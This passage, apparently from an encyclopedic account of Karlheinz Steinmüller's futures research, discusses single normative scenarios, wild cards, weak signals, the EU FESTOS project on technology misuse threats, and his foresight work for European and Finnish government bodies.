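Critics asked whether it was right to give each of these complex subjects only one scenario when the future is open. Gaßner and Steinmüller reply that the critics have confused two purposes. A company preparing for whatever may happen needs several exploratory scenarios that together cover the relevant possibilities. But one rich, concrete and well-told story is enough for people deciding what they want, because it gives them something to argue about. Gaßner and Steinmüller add that a nightmare version would achieve little because it would raise the same questions in negative form.

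They are probably right about the nightmare, but it is not the most useful alternative. A reader who dislikes James might want a future in which neighbours and paid carers do more of what he does, and neither "Tina" nor its negative includes that. Gaßner and Steinmüller mention that a group could write several normative scenarios for different goals, such as employment or ecological sustainability, but for the ministry they wrote one per subject. In 1997 Steinmüller had criticised forecasters for assuming a single path of technical development, and presenting only one desirable future can give readers much the same impression.

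The workshop may narrow the choice further, since participants have to translate their wishes into requirements for research and technology. That is natural when a research ministry is paying. But someone who wants more company in old age may need a different pension rule or a better bus service, and the procedure makes it easier to ask for new technology.

Steinmüller warned in 1997 that vivid stories can steer their readers. A related effect has good experimental support. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to judge the likelihood of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They asked another group to judge the likelihood of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher figure because the added detail made the story easier to believe,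 although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

Gaßner and Steinmüller state repeatedly that the stories are not forecasts, and they want workshop leaders to explain where a story came from before anyone reads it. They also explain that many of the stories seem so full of gadgets because the writers had to fit many ideas into a few pages, not because they meant to recommend such a life. These explanations help a careful reader, but they are less help to someone who reads "Tina" on its own, and they cannot make up for the futures that the writers left out.

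### Visions as objects of assessment

Other technology assessment scholars study such stories instead of writing them. Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2016), in *Technikfolgenabschätzung von soziotechnischen Zukünften*, use the term "sociotechnical futures" for all ideas that link technical with social change, from engineers' guiding visions to dystopias in the media. The paper reflects the view of Grunwald, a co-author, that assessors should examine how such ideas influence the present. *Technikzukünfte als Forschungsgegenstand der Geistes- und Sozialwissenschaften* includes some science fiction and film among the objects of study, and *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds* introduces a special topic on science fiction and technology assessment in the journal *TATuP*.

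Lösch and colleagues propose examining how present society appears in a vision and how the vision affects society. For the first part, a researcher studying "Tina" would begin with the irritations of the early 2000s that James removes, such as passwords and incompatible devices, and would also ask why the writers responded to the loneliness of old age with a better network. Lösch and colleagues argue that every imagined future favours some options over others. Their example is the care robot, which can distract attention from reorganising care homes. For the second part, the researcher would have to find out who in the ministry used the story, and for what.

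This approach also assesses the choice of a single future, which the nutshell claim overlooks. But Lösch and colleagues concede that assessors cannot be neutral observers. Clients increasingly ask them to help produce visions as well as judge them, and even a critical report changes the vision it discusses. Lösch and colleagues accept such work if assessors make their own role and influence clear. Gaßner and Steinmüller partly meet this condition, since they describe their procedure in detail and name their funder, but they don't examine what the funder stood to gain from attractive pictures of the research it was paying for.

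Any effect on policy would be hard to isolate. In their introduction and methods appendix, Gaßner and Steinmüller explain what the stories were for but do not name a funding decision that resulted from one. Several stories, including "Tina", illustrated guiding visions that the ministry had already adopted as research goals. If the ministry later funded work on networked homes, "Tina" may only have made an existing policy more appealing. The method has found some use in teaching. Steinbeis-SIBE, a German business school, has a reading list on scenarios that includes an English account of the method, published by Gaßner and Steinmüller in 2018.

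Steinmüller's research on the history of spaceflight provides clearer evidence that stories can influence technology. Many rocket pioneers recalled that novels had first drawn them to the subject. The engineer Hermann Oberth received 10,000 Reichsmarks to build a rocket that would advertise the premiere of Fritz Lang's film *Frau im Mond* (1929). The rocket never flew, but Steinmüller thinks the attempt advanced German rocketry considerably. The film's backers wanted to reach a mass audience, whereas the ministry's stories appeared on its websites and in an institute's workshop report.

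## Unlikely events and the European foresight projects

The research ministry's stories left out wild cards, but Steinmüller was working on a book about them in the same years. In *Wild Cards*, Angela and Karlheinz Steinmüller (2004) explain how to think about such events and describe 57 examples.

### Choosing an event

The term "wild card" entered futures research through business. In 1992 three institutes in France, Denmark and the United States defined a wild card as a future development or event with a relatively low probability but a likely high impact on business. The Steinmüllers think this definition understates what a wild card is, because both criteria come from risk analysis. For them, a wild card also changes the terms in which people think. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 had little effect on how people saw nuclear power, but Chernobyl in 1986 turned West German opinion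 against it for good. They call such events "Zukunftsbeben" (future quakes).

This describes Chernobyl well but is hard to apply in advance. An engineer can estimate how much radiation a damaged reactor would release, but not whether the accident would change a country's thinking. When Steinmüller returned to the subject with Aharon Hauptman, a technology forecaster in Tel Aviv, they used the simpler definition of low likelihood and high impact.

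Nobody can calculate the likelihood of a wild card, however, because it breaks the conditions under which past records were collected. Seismologists can estimate the risk of an earthquake in southern Germany because they have long records and the geology has not changed. The Steinmüllers ask whether the odds against a German government privatising the motorways within twenty years are ten to one or a hundred to one. To judge this, they recommend weighing arguments for and against and comparing similar cases. In 2017 the German parliament wrote a ban on selling the motorways into the constitution. It evidently considered a sale realistic enough to rule out, but nobody can say even now which odds were right in 2004.

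The catalogue covers innovation, the economy, politics, values, health and the environment. Judging by the titles in Steinmüller and Steinmüller's *Content Wild-Cards*, only eleven of the cases belong to innovation. One is the end of Moore's law, although Steinmüller had already forecast a levelling-off in 1997. That forecast is consistent with the wild card only if the wild card is an early or abrupt end.

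In *Surprising Scenarios*, Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018) argue that wild cards will largely shape the long-term future because there are so many of them. If each of the 57 events had a 1 per cent chance of happening in any decade, independently of the others, the chance of at least one happening would be 44 per cent in ten years and 82 per cent in thirty. Planners should therefore expect surprises, but they cannot work out from these figures which ones to prepare for.

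The American futurist John Petersen devised an index for choosing among unlikely events. Experts score each event on seven factors, including how far its effects reach, how fast they spread, how vulnerable people are and how strongly they would oppose the outcome. The index leaves out probability, so experts can use it when the odds are unknown. But it would therefore rank an asteroid strike above a long power cut, although most governments would do better to spend their money preparing for the power cut.

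### Tracing the effects of a breakthrough

One of the book's technological examples is a breakthrough that makes fuel cells light and cheap. At first, car makers can sell hydrogen cars and building owners can use fuel cells to store energy. Some companies act early and drive others out of the market. Cheap storage also makes solar power more useful, so more electricity can come from small local systems. Oil may then become less important, which would affect world politics.

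The Steinmüllers point out that technology assessors already know the problem of first-, second- and higher-order effects. The procedure is much the same, but an assessor usually begins with a technology that a client expects to arrive. With each step, more factors are involved and feedback matters more. If demand for oil falls, for instance, petrol becomes cheaper, which slows the switch to hydrogen. Counterintuitive effects are less plausible than obvious ones but more interesting and harder to control.

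Much of this chain of events has since begun without the breakthrough. Fuel-cell cars are still rare, but lithium-ion batteries, whose price fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2024, now power millions of cars and store solar electricity. The Steinmüllers traced the consequences of cheap storage well but linked them to the wrong device. The case also counts against their emphasis on sudden events, because batteries became cheap over more than a decade and a forecaster could have followed the trend.

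### Looking for early signs

Futures researchers try to notice wild cards before they happen by looking for weak signals, small changes that may hint at a larger one. Hauptman and Steinmüller stress that a signal has no meaning until somebody interprets it. They take an example from Nancy Kress's *Beggars* novels, in which a new kind of human does not sleep. A reader could treat this as a satire on people's shrinking hours of sleep, a guess about human evolution or a criticism of mental overload. Each interpretation would lead a researcher to look for different evidence.

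The 2004 book gives a good reason to distrust claims that somebody should have noticed the early signs of a wild card. After a wild card happens, people pick out the signs that pointed towards it and arrange them into a logical line of development, which makes them look much clearer than they were. A fair test would need a list of signals that researchers had recorded and interpreted beforehand, including all those that led nowhere.

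The EU project iKNOW, which ran from 2008 to 2011, produced something close to such a list. Its researchers collected more than a thousand wild cards and weak signals, some from science fiction, and described 60 of each in detail for experts to assess. The experts thought policymakers were poorly prepared even for the events that mattered most. That is only an opinion, but anyone could now compare the 120 descriptions with what has happened since.

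### FESTOS

Steinmüller took part in a much narrower search for technological surprises in FESTOS, an EU project on how criminals or terrorists might misuse emerging technologies. The project ran from March 2009 to October 2011, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, and looked ahead to 2030. A forecasting centre in Tel Aviv coordinated it. *Foresight of evolving security threats posed by emerging technologies* (Hauptman and Sharan, 2013) lists the other partners as the Finland Futures Research Centre in Turku, the Centre for Technology and Society at the Technical University of Berlin, EFP Consulting in Britain and the University of Lodz in Poland. Steinmüller belonged to the Berlin team.

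The researchers first described about 80 technologies that people might misuse. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, they approached about 2,000 experts in spring 2010, and 288 took part in a survey on a smaller selection. The experts estimated when each technology would be mature and rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how easy it would be to misuse and how severe the threat was. The researchers multiplied the two ratings to rank 33 technologies by their potential for abuse. Combined smartphone services came first, with 12.88 out of 25, followed by the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet) and cloud computing.

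The ranking is given in decimals but is much less precise than that. The project partners chose which experts to invite, and only about one in seven took part. Multiplying the ratings also gives a very easy but almost harmless misuse the same score of 5 as a very difficult but devastating one, though a government would treat them quite differently. The researchers themselves suspected that information technology and robotics scored highly partly because security experts were more familiar with them, which would be a serious weakness in a search for surprises.

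The researchers based the scenarios on unexpected misuses of technologies being developed for good purposes. Twenty-seven people attended a two-day workshop in June 2010, where they identified wild cards and drew futures wheels. A futures wheel has an event in the middle, its direct effects around it and the effects of those effects further out. Steinmüller then wrote sketches, and the experts commented on them. In an online survey, further experts judged how likely and plausible the draft scenarios were and suggested other outcomes.

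The four stories are about swarms of artificial insects, blackmail using people's genetic data, everyday products that fall apart, and a virus that changes how people behave. Each leaves open who is responsible. The insects, for example, might come from terrorists, radical environmentalists or a manufacturing error. The stories appeared again in 2019 in *Envisioning Uncertain Futures*, a volume on scenarios in security, mobility and water use.

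The third story, "At the Flea Market", began with a workshop idea about a society that depends on advanced products able to repair themselves, until the products start to disintegrate. One participant remarked in passing that people might sell such goods on the black market. When the team later reviewed the results, it changed the black market to a flea market, where people can find old things that still work. According to a note on Steinmüller's website, *szenarien ueber szenarien*, the team outlined the four scenarios and he wrote them like short science fiction stories. So the team was responsible for the survey and the choice of threats, while he supplied most of the characters and everyday detail.

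As in the ministry's stories, these details are part of the analysis. Deciding which old devices the characters would want back raises practical questions about dependence on a single kind of product, whereas rating severity from 1 to 5 does not.

The team also used the stories to derive three groups of early-warning indicators, covering the technology, the social and economic background, and possible perpetrators. The background indicators include a falling price and growing public acceptance. Both accompany almost every successful product, so on their own they would cause constant false alarms. The team wanted analysts to combine all three groups, but the information about perpetrators has to come from the police and intelligence services.

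### Other work for European bodies

It is harder to tell what Steinmüller contributed to his other European projects. His *Short CV* lists him as a former member of the EU expert group Global Europe 2030/2050, which published scenarios for the Union in 2012 as joint work. He also lists RACE 2050, a project on the future of Europe's transport industries, among his 2015 reference projects. Experts in that project rated transport wild cards by likelihood, impact on different parts of the industry and importance for decision-makers. Hauptman and two colleagues published the results without Steinmüller.

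His role at the OECD is clearer. In October 2020 he presented wild cards at an online meeting of government foresight specialists, in a session the OECD held with the European Environment Agency. Participants then worked through the good and bad effects that events such as a vegetarian revolution or the disintegration of the web would have on their own work. The vegetarian revolution came from the 2004 catalogue. One participant, quoted in the OECD's *Government Foresight Community Annual Meeting Report 2020* (2020), planned to use the cards at home and to invent others to challenge colleagues' scenarios. The comment shows that the exercise was easy to reuse, but not whether any government changed a plan because of it.

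The exercise follows from a paper he wrote for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency. According to his summary, *preparing for the unpredictable*, policymakers will take wild cards seriously only if they can "play" with them. He also argues that adding wild cards to scenarios is useful but exploring them separately is more important. This makes sense, because people who have spent months on a scenario tend to choose disruptions that leave it intact.

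His next project for the European Environment Agency, in 2021 and 2022, dealt with scenarios for a sustainable Europe. The published set describes four ways Europe might be sustainable in 2050, including rule by technocrats and life in small ecological communities. Readers can therefore compare desirable futures, which they could not do with the German research ministry's single stories. A large group produced the scenarios, and Steinmüller's publication list does not specify his share.

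The first part of the Finnish government's report on the future, Valtioneuvosto's *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (2025), contains four scenarios for 2045, followed by a short chapter and an annex on wild cards. Officials from all the ministries prepared the report. Steinmüller lists a contribution called "Scenarios can be enriched with wild cards", which is the short chapter's title in English. The ministries use wild cards as disruptions that readers can add to the four scenarios. This follows the more modest part of his advice to the Dutch agency.

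### Neither prediction nor planning

At a workshop in Munich in March 1999, Steinmüller said that futures research can give early warning and suggest useful courses of action, as long as the researchers understand the present well, but that it cannot predict or plan the future. CAP, a policy research centre in Munich, organised the workshop, and its *Scenarios for the 21st Century* summarises his talk. In the afterword to his 1997 report, he had attacked the illusion that things will go on as before.

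His example in Munich was the information society in 2015. The SFZ had built two scenarios from more than 100 trends. One was a divided society with growing social and environmental problems, and in the other, reforms made society more sustainable and less unequal. The researchers then added wild cards to test the logic of each scenario. A crash in world financial markets or the failure of the euro was enough to overturn that logic. The result was a third scenario, the "populist information society", in which supply chains break and states close themselves off.

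The financial crash came in 2008, and the euro survived a severe crisis soon afterwards. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, and the United States began a trade war with China in 2018. The SFZ had not forecast these events, and its third scenario was wrong in at least one respect, since the euro still exists. But a ministry that took that scenario seriously in 1999 would have had a reason to ask which imports were essential.

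He also suggested in Munich that technology and economics dominate in the short term, while values and culture matter more in the long term. He described three broad paths for the coming century. People might live within nature's limits, rebuild nature with technology, or free themselves from nature as far as possible. A society that wants to anticipate technology would therefore have to discuss both what engineers can build and which relationship with nature it prefers.

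The SFZ's use of wild cards also partly answers the objection that nobody can rank or test them. Planners can check whether a strategy would survive a shock without knowing the shock's exact probability. A hospital that considers a flood, a cyberattack and a gas shortage may find that emergency power helps in all three. But the exercise does not settle how much fuel to store, because that depends on the probability of a long power cut, which the planners still don't know.

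A list of wild cards cannot be proved wrong in the way a dated forecast can, because an unlikely event may fail to happen without contradicting the list. In 1997 Steinmüller had required foresight to be reasoned and checkable. Critics can check whether a wild card is physically possible and whether its supposed effects follow, but they cannot check the choice of that event over thousands of others. Hauptman and Steinmüller concede that there is no easy answer to the complaint that nobody can prepare for everything. They suggest setting priorities and watching for weak signals, and admit that research on weak signals needs more work.

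The difficulty is greatest with existential dangers to humanity, the subject of a 2021 article by Steinmüller and Lars Gerhold. There are no past cases of human extinction from which to calculate a frequency, and nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast. Forecasts therefore have to rest on arguments about causes and safeguards rather than on a track record.

Another objection is that people who read about one disaster after another may become afraid. The Steinmüllers recognise both panic and denial as common responses to uncertainty. Late in 1999, when many people feared that computers would fail at the new year, some Germans bought emergency generators and Americans bought up army rations. Companies and authorities checked their computers, and little went wrong. The Steinmüllers attribute this partly to the precautions. The evidence is less clear than they suggest, because countries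 that spent far less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures.

*Gefühlte Zukunft* ("Felt Future", 2022), which Steinmüller includes among his publications, discusses whether emotions influence futures researchers' choice of subjects and methods and their presentation of results, and where foresight turns into "fearsight". FESTOS would be a good case to examine. Its researchers were assigned to look for threats, whereas the 2004 book also covers welcome surprises, such as an effective treatment for AIDS and the peaceful revolution in East Germany. Someone who reads only the four FESTOS stories will come away with a gloomy view of new technology.

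Steinmüller tried to limit this effect in the writing. He and Hauptman warn that a writer's prejudices can enter a scenario through metaphors and adjectives, and recommend that a small group of editors or experts review the text. In "At the Flea Market" they wanted to avoid disparaging the new products. The team considered calling the story "To Dust and Ashes" but rejected the title as too pathetic.
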